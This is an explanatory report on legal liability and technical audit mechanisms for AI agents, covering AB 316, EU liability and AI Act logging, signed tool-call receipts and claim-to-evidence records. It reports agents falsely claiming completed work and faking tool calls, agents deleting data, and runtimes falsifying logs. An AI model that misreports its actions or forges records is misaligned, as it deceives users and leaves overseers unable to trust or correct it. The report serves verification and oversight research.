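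For this claim, the shop only needs to trace the error to a company. It doesn't have to distinguish between the orchestrator and the subagent, because the vendor runs both. If a separate company ran the refund agent through A2A, the label "agent" on its messages would be enough to identify that company as the source of "refund issued". The vendor needs finer attribution to repair its product, or to claim against the model developer if the model made the mistake. That claim could be difficult even with a perfect trace, because the developer may not have promised in its terms that the model would copy every reference correctly, and the vendor built a system that never checked the result.

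The vendor usually holds the traces that the shop would need in a dispute with it. A shop that negotiates the right to audit the vendor's invoices should therefore also ask for the right to see the traces of disputed conversations. Without that right, the shop may have to start legal proceedings before it can find out whether it has a case.

### California's AB 316

A California law passed in 2025 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, and it became law on 13 October (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). None of the companies in this chain could use that defence, because the shop used the agent, the vendor developed or modified it, and the model developer made the underlying model.

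Under the definition in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs. The refund agent clearly does this. The payment service's software probably doesn't if it only compares a reference with a stored payment, but its operator would have little use for the barred defence anyway.

The law still lets a defendant raise many other arguments and present evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, and on the comparative fault of others. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

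The shop may therefore use the trace as evidence that the vendor failed to include a check and should bear part of the loss, but it may not use the same trace to argue that it is not liable because the orchestrator chose the wrong reference by itself. Courts will sometimes have to decide which argument a defendant is really making.

AB 316 doesn't give the customer a new right to compensation or require anyone to keep logs. The customer still needs a legal basis for a claim, such as contract or negligence. The bill's sponsor had more serious cases in mind than a missing refund. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), she refers to cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm or suicide. But the bill's wording covers "a harm" of any kind.

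### An unpaid refund under the EU's product liability rules

New European Union rules on defective products will give some injured people much better access to evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, a date that still appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, but a correction in May 2026 moved it one day earlier. The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products, though an update can bring an older agent under the new rules if the update counts as a substantial modification.

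Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Software counts as a product, even if customers only use it online. The directive's explanatory recitals mention AI systems specifically and treat their developers as manufacturers.

Only natural persons can claim compensation in their own right, so the shop can't use the directive to recover its costs if it is a company. Someone who has taken over an injured person's claim, such as an insurer, can also bring it. The compensation covers these kinds of damage:

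- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property or its destruction, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for professional purposes

The unpaid $240 isn't one of the kinds of damage the directive lists. The customer has suffered no injury and lost no data, and the coffee machine went back to the shop undamaged. Under the directive's recitals, pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss without such damage, should not by itself lead to liability. An overdraft charge wouldn't change this, because the directive covers material losses that result from one of the listed kinds of damage, and the charge would result from a missing payment.

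A defect would also be hard to prove in the refund claim. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which the recitals distinguish from fitness for use. An agent that fails to pay refunds is unfit for its job, but not obviously unsafe. The recitals also exclude information as such from the definition of a product. Their examples are media files, e-books and source code, so it is unclear whether the exclusion would cover an agent's false message. A court would not have to decide this, because the refund claim already fails on damage.

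The customer still has other claims, because the directive leaves contract law and other national rules on liability in place.

### When a false report destroys someone's data

The directive could apply if a false completion claim led to the loss of private data. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to copy family photos to a new storage account and then delete the originals. The copying fails, but the assistant reports that every photo is in the new account and deletes the originals. The directive covers the destruction of private data such as these photos, though there may be no material loss to compensate if a free backup exists. A company whose agent deleted business records, as in the Replit case, could not claim, nor could an individual whose lost data was used partly for work.

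The person can sue with the chat and the empty storage account as evidence. If these make the claim plausible, the court must require the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include the trace of the copying. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the company may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying its evidence, so a court could ask for a readable account of the tool calls instead of thousands of pages of raw logs. The company can also request relevant evidence from the person.

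The directive also allows courts to presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

| Situation | Presumption |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
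| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The product was defective, the defect caused the damage, or both |

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. The last one seems designed for cases like the photos, because the recitals list machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty. Under the recitals, a claimant also doesn't have to explain how an AI system works or why that makes the cause hard to prove.

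However, the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has. If the vendor never stored a trace, the claimant can't obtain one, and it isn't clear that the first presumption would apply. The claimant might still rely on the last presumption. The claimant is in a better position if a law requires the product to have a logging function and it has none, because the recitals list this as a reason to presume a defect.

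The claimant also doesn't have to attribute the damage to one component. If a defective model made the whole assistant defective, the manufacturers of the assistant and the model can both be liable, and the claimant can demand the full amount from either. The assistant's manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party contributed to the damage, and it can't exclude that liability in its terms of use.

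Component attribution becomes important when the liable companies divide the compensation among themselves, since one that has paid can seek a contribution from the others. A component's manufacturer is exempt if it proves that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. In the photo example, the model developer might show that the tool reported an error but the assistant's runtime never passed it to the model. To show this, the developer would need a trace that contains both the tool's reply and the model's input. However, a manufacturer that built a small supplier's software into its product has no recourse against that supplier if it waived that right in the contract.

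### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the *EU AI Act* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which a system may present a risk, and to monitor how it operates after its release. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider (which develops the system or has it developed) and the deployer (which uses it professionally) must each keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), also requires deployers to follow the system's instructions and appoint competent people to oversee it.

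None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Its recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
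| Systems that are, or form a safety component of, products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in Annex III, and refunding a coffee machine doesn't fit any of them. An agent that decides whether someone receives a public benefit is more likely to qualify. The authority might then have to keep logs that could be checked if the agent falsely reported a benefit as paid, while the shop has no such duty.

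Even then, Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of which component made the claim. It requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. For remote biometric identification, it also requires the logs to identify the people who verified the results, but it has no similar rule for models. A provider could therefore argue that a log of the whole system's actions and final outputs is enough. An authority could reply that nobody can properly monitor a system of several agents without knowing which one reported what. Both readings are plausible. Huang raises a related objection to Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems without specifying whether people should oversee single operations or the final outcome.

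The rules on suppliers could help fill this gap. Under Article 25, as the European Union amended it in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. If compliance required traces from a supplier's subagent, the provider would have grounds to demand them. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. However, these agreements are meant for regulatory compliance and don't give the customer a right to see the traces.

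For some systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying model, the EU's AI Office can order a company to explain how the system works and to retain relevant data. It can use these powers to check compliance with the Act, but not to settle a customer's claim. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, and these guidelines could specify whether logs must identify the component behind each report.

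## Signed records of tool calls: receipts from the runtime and from the recipient

A log helps settle a dispute only if it is accurate, and the company that runs an agent usually writes the log. The agent may also be able to tamper with it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside evaluators on a security incident, found successfully faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts examined, all on a small scale. This is a good reason to keep some records where the agent can't reach them.

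A receipt is a signed record of a tool call and its result. One 2026 paper proposes that the runtime sign the receipt, and another proposes that the service receiving the call sign it. Both designs keep the signing key away from the model, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened.

### Hashes and two kinds of signature

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, which both designs use, produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A receipt can therefore hold the hash of a long reply instead of the reply itself. Anyone who has the reply can later hash it and check whether the result matches the hash in the receipt.

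A hash doesn't show who made it, since anyone can compute one. An HMAC adds a secret key to the calculation, so only someone with the key can produce the right result for a given text. Checking an HMAC means repeating the calculation with the same key, so anyone who can check one can also forge one.

A public-key signature separates the ability to check signatures from the ability to create them. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the private key produced a signature, but nobody can use it to sign.

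With either method, a valid result shows that someone with the key signed this exact text. The text may still be false.

### Receipts signed by the runtime

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system whose runtime signs a receipt for every tool call it executes. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular output. Basu rejects them for everyday assistants because each proof takes minutes and a model that ran correctly can still write something false.

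NabaOS handles a request as follows:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime executes it.
2. The runtime writes a receipt, signs it with an HMAC and stores it.
3. The model gets the tool's reply and the receipt's number, but not the key or the full receipt.
4. The model writes its response. It labels each claim by type, for example as tool output or as an inference, and cites the receipt that supports it.
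5. A program compares the claims with the receipts.
6. The user sees the response with a trust level, such as "Fully Verified" or "Unreliable".

This table shows what a receipt for the $240 refund might contain.

| Field | Possible content | In the signature formula? |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique number | Yes |
| tool_name | "request_refund" | Yes |
| input_hash | Hash of the payment reference and the amount | Yes |
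| output_hash | Hash of "accepted, queued" | Yes |
| timestamp_ms | The time of the call | Yes |
| duration_ms | 150 | No |
| result_count | 1 | No |
| facts | Amount: $240. Status: queued | No |

The published formula for the signature leaves out the result count, the facts and the duration, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. The actual software may differ, but under the formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change "queued" to "processed" without invalidating the signature. To detect the change, an auditor would need to check the original reply against the signed hash and then read it, so a company that uses such receipts should keep the replies too.

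The check depends on the type of claim. If the model labels a claim as tool output, the program looks up the receipt, verifies its HMAC and checks the claim against the count and facts in the receipt. If the model reports that a search found nothing, the result count must be zero. If it cites a web page, the agent must have opened that page. An inference passes when the facts behind it are in a receipt, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

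Claude added the labels in about 92% of responses, GPT-4 in 88%, and models with downloadable weights in 85%. NabaOS treats an unlabelled response as having no evidence, but it can still detect an invented receipt number, a wrong count or a false report that a search found nothing.

### Detection rates in prepared and live runs

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Each consists of a user's request, simulated tool output and a response. Basu inserted an error into 1,200 of the responses and left the other 600 correct.

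| Inserted error (200 of each) | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found", although the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports that NabaOS detected 91% of the errors overall, flagged 4% of the correct responses and added 12 milliseconds per response. The best alternative in the test, a small classifier that uses features of the response, detected 68%.

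The overall rate doesn't fit the table. Each kind of error occurs equally often, so the six rates give an overall rate of 87%, but the paper's rates for the four languages average 91%. It is also unclear why the program missed 5.8% of the invented calls, because Basu describes looking up a receipt as a deterministic test.

A more serious weakness is that the inserted errors closely match what the receipts record. For example, one kind of error is a wrong number of results, and the receipt has a field for that number. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler.

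Results for a related design suggest that live runs are harder to check than fixed examples. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) checks an agent's final message against signed receipts of its calls to MCP servers. The check was right on 93.2% of a fixed set of 250 examples. On 60 live runs with deliberately introduced faults, it caught 25 of the 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 supported ones. If this small sample is typical, holding back every flagged message would delay more than a third of the accurate ones.

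Maxwell's receipts also help audits by recording separately whether a tool ran and whether it succeeded. If a tool runs and returns an error, the receipt has executed=true and ok=false, while MCP's task status for the same call would be "completed". If the server rejects a request before running it, both values are false. If the server crashes during the call, the receipt has executed=true and ok=false, so an agent can tell that the call may have had an effect before the crash.

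### What the operator of the runtime could forge

The secret key prevents the model from forging receipts, but whoever operates the runtime has the key and could write a receipt for any call. This matters little for Basu's purpose, which is to catch a model's false claims before the user relies on them, but much more in a dispute. In the refund example, the vendor operates the runtime, so the shop would have to trust the vendor's receipts. If the vendor gave the shop the key to check them, the shop could forge receipts too, and an adjudicator couldn't tell which side had written a given receipt.

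*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes another system based on HMACs and presents their use as a trade-off. Computing an HMAC takes microseconds, but the resulting audit record isn't proof to an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when several companies' agents share one key, a valid HMAC shows only that some holder of the key produced it, so the record can't be attributed to one company.

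Public-key signatures solve part of the problem. Maxwell uses them, and keeps the private key in a separate process between the agent and its MCP servers. With such receipts, the shop could check the vendor's signature without being able to forge it, and the vendor could not easily deny having signed. But the vendor would still have the private key and could sign a false record.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a runtime can protect its own records. They added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. They then made the runtime omit a model's reply from the record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain still verified in all 28 runs because the runtime had falsified the records before hashing them.

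Trusting the runtime can still be reasonable if the model is the most likely source of the error. In the Antigravity case, a public-key receipt for the test command would have let the user compare its output hash with the results in the chat. A missing receipt would have pointed to the model, while a matching hash would have pointed to one of the tools. This reasoning assumes that the software that issues the receipts works correctly, but the user doesn't have to rule out every fault in the rest of the product.

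### Receipts signed by the service that receives the call

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) objects that Basu's receipts can't protect against a compromised operator, and proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt instead. The protocol, called Sello, is meant for owners who don't control the computers their agents run on. In the refund example, the shop would be the owner, the vendor the operator, and the payment service the signer.

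Sello issues a receipt in these steps:

1. The agent calls the payment service and presents an authorization token, which is a signed file showing that the agent may act for the shop. The token also contains the shop's public key for encryption.
2. The payment service checks the token's signature and reads the shop's key from it.
3. It carries out the request or refuses it.
4. It writes the receipt, with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the time, a status, and hashes of the request and the reply.
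5. It encrypts the receipt with the shop's public key, so that only the shop's private key can open it.
6. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key and sends it to a public log.

Putting the shop's key inside the signed token prevents a compromised agent from substituting another key, because any change would invalidate the token's signature.

The public log is a list, and its operator can only add entries to it. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one number represents the whole list. Proving that a receipt is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes. Independent witnesses sign the final number, so the operator can't quietly change or remove an old entry.

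To find its receipts, the shop computes the token's hash and asks the log for entries filed under that hash. For each entry, it checks the log's proof, looks up the payment service's public key in a registry and verifies the signature. It then decrypts the receipt. Outsiders can see the token's hash and which service signed a receipt, but not the receipt's contents.

The receipt contains only hashes of the request and reply, so the shop needs the originals to learn what they were. It can ask the vendor for the trace and check it against the receipt. If the vendor had edited the trace to show the payment service replying "refund completed", the hash of that reply would not match the one in the receipt.

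Figuera's protocol also deals with stolen signing keys. A thief could put any date in a receipt, but the shop would use the time the log added it. Receipts logged after the service revoked its key would be invalid. Those logged earlier would remain valid, including any that the thief had signed.

Figuera measured only speed and size. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds of computing time. The log was a stand-in within the same program, so these figures exclude the time to send receipts over a network. The tests used no real payment service or AI agent, and they did not measure whether owners would catch more false reports. The security argument is informal, although it relies on standard cryptographic methods.

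The main obstacle is that each service has to agree to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and sees little reason for a service to start issuing receipts on its own. A legal requirement might help, and so might payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts, or customers who pay more for services that issue them. The protocol would also need a better way to establish which public key belongs to which service, because the present registry is temporary.

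Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and concludes that only Sello has all four of its main properties, including a signature by the recipient. But the comparison scores Signet, one of the seven, "no" on recipient signatures, even though the paper describes MCP servers in Signet as signing their own responses. The basic idea of a recipient's signature is therefore less unusual than the comparison suggests.

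Agent runtimes seldom keep records that an outsider can check without trusting the runtime. Dai and colleagues found none that do among the 16 agent frameworks they examined. A language model did the main review, and a second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs its models' reasoning so that its own servers can recognise it later, but signatures that others can use to verify tool calls need further specification.

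A recipient's signature is also of limited use when the recipient isn't independent. Replit ran both the agent and the database the agent deleted, so a receipt from the database would also have come from Replit. When an agent edits files on the user's own computer, there may be no outside recipient. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a separate program that signs every call requiring a credential, such as a password or access token. Local file edits don't pass through this program, so it records them as reported by the runtime.

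### The refund under both designs

Suppose that both the runtime and the payment service had issued receipts for the refund. This is what an auditor could establish from them.

| Question | Receipt from the runtime | Receipt from the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent request $240 with the old reference? | Yes, given the original request and trust in the vendor | Yes, given the original request and trust in the payment service |
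| Was the reply "accepted, queued"? | Yes, given the original reply and trust in the vendor | Yes, given the original reply and trust in the payment service |
| Which component made the call? | The published fields don't show this | Only if each component has its own token |
| Was the payment reference correct? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did the customer receive the money? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Should the agent have made another call? | Unknown | Unknown |

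The receipts would be good evidence that the payment service never reported the refund as complete. The change from "queued" to "issued" must therefore have happened afterwards. To establish that the subagent made the change, an auditor would still need the subagent's report, because a receipt covers the call and not what a model later writes about it.

Whether NabaOS would catch "refund issued" depends on which facts its developer extracts from the payment service's replies. If those facts include the status, "issued" conflicts with "queued". If the receipt contains only the amount and the reference, the claim could match it and get the label "Fully Verified". In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims with this label were correct, but the constructed scenarios provide little evidence about refunds that fail later.

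The orchestrator's message would be harder to check, because Basu's procedure assumes that the model writing the response has received the tool's reply and the receipt number. The orchestrator received only "refund issued", so the runtime would have to pass the receipt number along with the subagent's report or search the subagent's receipts itself.

Maxwell's check might also accept the claim. The payment service's reply was a normal result, so the receipt would have ok=true. The check mainly covers the type, number and targets of actions, none of which distinguishes a queued refund from a completed one.

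Sello has a similar problem. Its status can be "success", "error" or "denied", and none of these fits a queued refund. The payment service would probably report "success", because it accepted the request. The shop would then have a cryptographically valid receipt marked "success" for a refund that never took place. Services can add their own fields to the receipt, so the payment service could include "queued" there, but the shop's software would have to read that field.

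Neither design automatically records what happens that night, because the payment service rejects the refund while processing its queue, without a new call from the agent. *PCM* (2026), a protocol in which agents send each other signed evidence, makes the general point that a record that a call happened doesn't prove the resulting state is current, because a later event can undo it.

The vendor could deal with this by having the runtime check the refund's status the next morning. That second call would get its own receipt, which would prove that the payment service reported the refund as "rejected" at that time. But the status check would reveal the problem even without a signature. The signature becomes useful if the vendor later denies receiving the rejection, or if the payment service denies sending it.

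### Calls that leave no receipt

Receipts can make it fairly easy to catch an agent that claims a call it never made. If the subagent had written that it had confirmed the payment with the payment service, NabaOS would find no receipt for a status check. A missing receipt is strong evidence that the call never happened, as long as the runtime executes every call and issues a receipt for each one. When another company's runtime makes the calls, a missing receipt is no longer strong evidence, and NabaOS has to use other checks, such as opening the web pages that the agent cites, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds.

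In Sello, a missing receipt is weaker evidence. The agent may not have made the call, but the service may also not issue receipts, or the log may have failed to return one. A log that returns only 10 of 20 matching receipts can supply valid proofs for all 10, and the owner won't notice that the rest are missing. The existing public log that Sello uses may not support a search by token. The owner could download the whole log, or the service could send each receipt to several logs. A log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, but Sello's first version doesn't provide for this.

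A call that an agent made but no record contains is harder to discover. Suppose the agent requested the refund twice, but the vendor's log shows only one request. A valid signature on that log doesn't reveal the other request. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves this with two possible histories that leave the same log. In one, the agent made only the logged request, and in the other it also made a request that the log omits. Someone who sees only the log can't tell which history happened, however well the log is protected against later changes.

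Zhao illustrates this with an invented case. A firm's agent log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, and the log's signatures and hash chain are valid. The mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, shows four from the agent's account. Comparing the two reveals the fourth email but not who sent it, since a person may have used the same account.

Zhao's argument also implies that disproving a general claim takes less evidence than confirming it. If the shop says that an employee approves every refund, a single refund missing from a complete list of approvals disproves the claim. To confirm it, an auditor needs evidence that no refund is missing from the records.

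Numbering records consecutively can reveal some omissions. In *HANSARD* (2026), separate monitoring programs number the records on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If the shop finds receipts 1 and 3 but not 2, it knows one is missing. The numbering doesn't reveal calls made outside the monitored channels. *Agent Authenticator* also includes a signed signal at intervals, so an administrator who switches off the signing program leaves a detectable gap.

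Comparing two independently written records can reveal more. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the runtime that recorded every message to and from the model, along with the computer's processes and file changes. An entry found only in the ledger was omitted from the runtime's record, while one found only in the runtime's record may have been invented. Using rules fixed before the test, this comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test, language models read records without the ledger. The model that best distinguished altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals.

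The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the coding agent SWE-agent sometimes refused the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. Because of this and one similar problem, 19 of its 28 runs in one part of the study had tool calls missing from their records. Those calls never ran, so receipts from a runtime or a recipient wouldn't have shown them either.

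The operator could in principle also rewrite the outside ledger. For 84 runs, the researchers therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and these matched the ledger exactly. The provider's copy could be useful evidence in a dispute between the shop and its vendor, but it covers only messages to and from the model. When the researchers had a runtime give the model a false test result, the record of model messages contained the same false result, while the separate record of processes showed that the test had failed.

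The shop already has access to a second record of refunds, the payment service's list of requests and their outcomes, and can compare it with the vendor's log each morning. A refund on the list but not in the log may be an unrecorded call, and one in the log but not on the list may never have reached the payment service. This requires no new protocol, but the shop has to trust the list, which won't show which model wrote a false report. The list will show that the $240 refund was rejected, if the shop makes the comparison after the queue has run.

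## Tying each claim to its author and its evidence

An agent can cite real evidence for a false claim. In a published test of browser agents, an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B had to log in to a practice website. It logged in, noticed a "Logout" link, and correctly took this as a sign of success. It then clicked the link, which logged it out and made the "Login" link reappear. The agent finished with the report "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

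The link was on the page, so a signed receipt for the agent's last look at the page would have been valid. But the site shows that link to visitors who are not logged in, so the evidence contradicts the claim. The tester's software caught the error because it checked for a "Logout" link after the run instead of relying on the agent's report.

The agent falsely reported success in 34 of 89 runs, and the rate ranged from 10% to 60% across sessions. Mistral Small passed all 20 of its runs on the same task, so not every model has this fault. One person ran these tests, and the company that served the Llama model has since withdrawn it, so nobody can repeat the tests under the same conditions.

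One step earlier, the agent did have evidence for its claim. The "Logout" link was on the page after the third step, but the next click made that observation out of date. An auditor therefore needs to know what an agent saw and when, and in a system with several components, which component saw it.

### LEDGER's graph from claims to evidence

In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe a program that runs beside an agent and turns its trace into a graph of points joined by labelled arrows. A reviewer can start at a claim and follow the arrows back to the files, commands and tests behind it. The prototype works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and doesn't rely on Codex to describe its own work.

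The graph has three layers.

| Layer | Contents | How LEDGER builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace Records | Messages, tool calls and results, with links to the original transcript | Ordinary software extracts them by fixed rules |
| Evidence Nodes | One unit of work, such as a command with its output, or one object, such as a file or a plot | A model groups Trace Records |
| Workflow Nodes | One phase of the task: context, plan, inspection, execution, validation or claim | A model groups Evidence Nodes |

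The model also draws the arrows, which have six types.

| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work |
| uses | A piece of work takes a file or other object as input |
| produces | A piece of work creates or changes an object |
| informs | A result shapes a later analysis, plan or action |
| checked_by | A later test or review checks a change or result |
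| supports | Evidence justifies a claim or decision |

In the data-analysis example, the agent had to clean hourly air-quality measurements and describe the typical daily pattern. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing, so the agent changed the script, ran it again and checked the output. In the graph, a reviewer can trace the reported pattern to the plot and tables, and then to the failed run, the repair and the successful run. The table of missing values is next to the results, so the reviewer can also judge whether there was enough data.

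The coding example shows more clearly how a graph can clarify a completion claim. The agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python network library, to find a shortest path that visits given points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions treat missing points, and added a safeguard and another test. Its final report mentions one passing test run, but the graph shows which run covered which behaviour, so a reviewer can see that the first run didn't test the safeguard.

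These examples show that LEDGER can organise two real sessions usefully. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how accurate its graphs are or whether reviewers find errors faster with them. They also describe no false final report in either session, so it is unclear whether the graph would have exposed one.

The main risk comes from using a model to build the upper two layers. It could misread the refund subagent's work, just as the subagent misread the payment service's reply, and draw a "supports" arrow from "accepted, queued" to "refund issued". Kim and colleagues accept that the model's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the Trace Records visible and recommend testing whether the same session produces the same graph each time.

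LEDGER also has no arrow type for contradiction. In the login example, the graph could give the "Login" link a false "supports" arrow or leave that arrow out, but it could not mark the link as evidence against the claim. Kim and colleagues do suggest showing missing support in future versions. A vendor with several agents would also need a way to distinguish an orchestrator's messages from those of its subagents, because LEDGER puts all agent messages in one category, "assistant message".

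### Intact records and real support in "Actions with Receipts"

A link from a claim to its evidence only helps if both come from the same run. Suppose one customer's refund succeeds on Monday and another's fails on Tuesday. If somebody attaches Monday's reply from the payment service to Tuesday's message, both records are genuine, but together they wrongly suggest that Tuesday's refund succeeded.

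Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose a record that makes such swaps detectable. For each claim, the runtime stores:

- the position of the claim in the agent's output, down to the first and last character, and a hash of its words
- the passages that the agent cites, with their positions, exact text and hashes
- a hash of all events in the run, in order, up to and including the answer
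- the version of each document and whether the agent had access to it

It then combines these into one hash:

joint hash = SHA-256(label ‖ events ‖ claim ‖ position ‖ passages ‖ versions)

The sign ‖ means the software joins the parts end to end. The label identifies the format, the position is plain text, and the other four parts are themselves hashes. To check a record, a program copies the claim from the original message at the stored position and recomputes every hash. If Monday's reply has replaced Tuesday's, the results no longer match the record.

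Hu and colleagues tested this with 1,280 substitutions, 128 of each of ten kinds, and detected 1,275. When a genuine claim appeared in the wrong place, the joint record revealed 99% of cases. A simpler record, a citation with a separate trace, revealed 18%, or 23% with a shared run number added. The researchers don't explain the five misses, which are surprising for a method that compares exact hashes.

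But an intact record can still contain evidence that doesn't support the claim, as in the login example. Hu and colleagues therefore report separately whether the record is intact and whether the passage supports the claim. To measure the difference, two people labeled 384 pairs of claims and cited passages, and a third settled disagreements. The published rates imply that half of the claims had real support, and give these counts.

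| Check | Supported claims accepted, of 192 | Unsupported claims accepted, of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| The record is intact | 190 | 180 |
| The claim and the passage share enough words | 170 | 62 |
| A model trained to recognise whether one text implies another | 167 | 28 |
| An LLM judge | 170 | 23 |
| Shared words, plus rules against conflicts | 164 | 14 |

A company that accepted every claim with an intact record would have accepted 180 of the 192 unsupported ones.

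The last method was best at rejecting unsupported claims. It first checks that the passage contains the claim itself or at least half of its words, then that every number, name and time in the claim appears in the passage. It also rejects the pair if it finds one of 23 listed conflicts, such as "opened" in one text and "closed" in the other. It accepted 7% of the unsupported claims in the main test and about 9% of those with kinds of error deliberately held out of the development examples.

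These rules might miss the subagent's error. Suppose the payment service's full reply had been "refund of $240 accepted, queued" and the subagent had written "refund of $240 issued". Three of the claim's four words, counting "240", are in the reply, which is more than half. The amounts match, and "queued" and "issued" are not on the list of conflicts, so the method would accept the claim. A vendor could add that pair but would have to anticipate every similar change of wording.

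The records alone didn't improve the agents' work. In a separate experiment with 2,550 tasks, adding them left task success at 71.4% and acceptance of unsupported claims at 28.8%. When the agents also used rules to decide when they had enough evidence and to reject conflicts, acceptance of unsupported claims fell to 6.2% and task success rose to 72.8%. A record can prevent a false report only if some component acts on the result of a check.

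This evidence comes from one paper. Others can replay one small example from its supplementary material, but they would need more data to recompute the main results. The design also assumes that the runtime records events honestly, so a dishonest operator could forge the records. The evidence in these experiments consists of passages of text, which are easier to preserve than the changing state of a payment database.

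### Author fields in OpenTelemetry and PROV

Neither LEDGER nor the joint record has a dedicated field for which component wrote a claim. Two existing standards are more useful for this.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its traces consist of spans, each of which records one operation and can include the ID of the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a span for calling an agent, with fields for the agent's ID, name and version. The ID is required only where applicable, and the name and version only when available. In the refund example, the orchestrator's span could contain the subagent's span, which could contain the span for the call to the payment service.

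This structure shows which component called which, and the recorded output can show who wrote a sentence. An auditor still has to infer that the orchestrator based its message to the customer on the subagent's report. The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes an identifier for each tool call, but no field that links a sentence to the call it is based on. It also has no separate fields for the parent agent or for the person or company an agent represents. A vendor could store a check's result and an explanation in the list's evaluation fields, but would have to add a field for who made the check.

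The conventions are also still changing. The definitions of agent spans had the status "Development" in April 2026. Greptime (2026) reported in May that version 1.41 distinguished calls to remote agents from calls inside the same program. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the conventions for generative AI now have their own repository, so developers can find current field names there.

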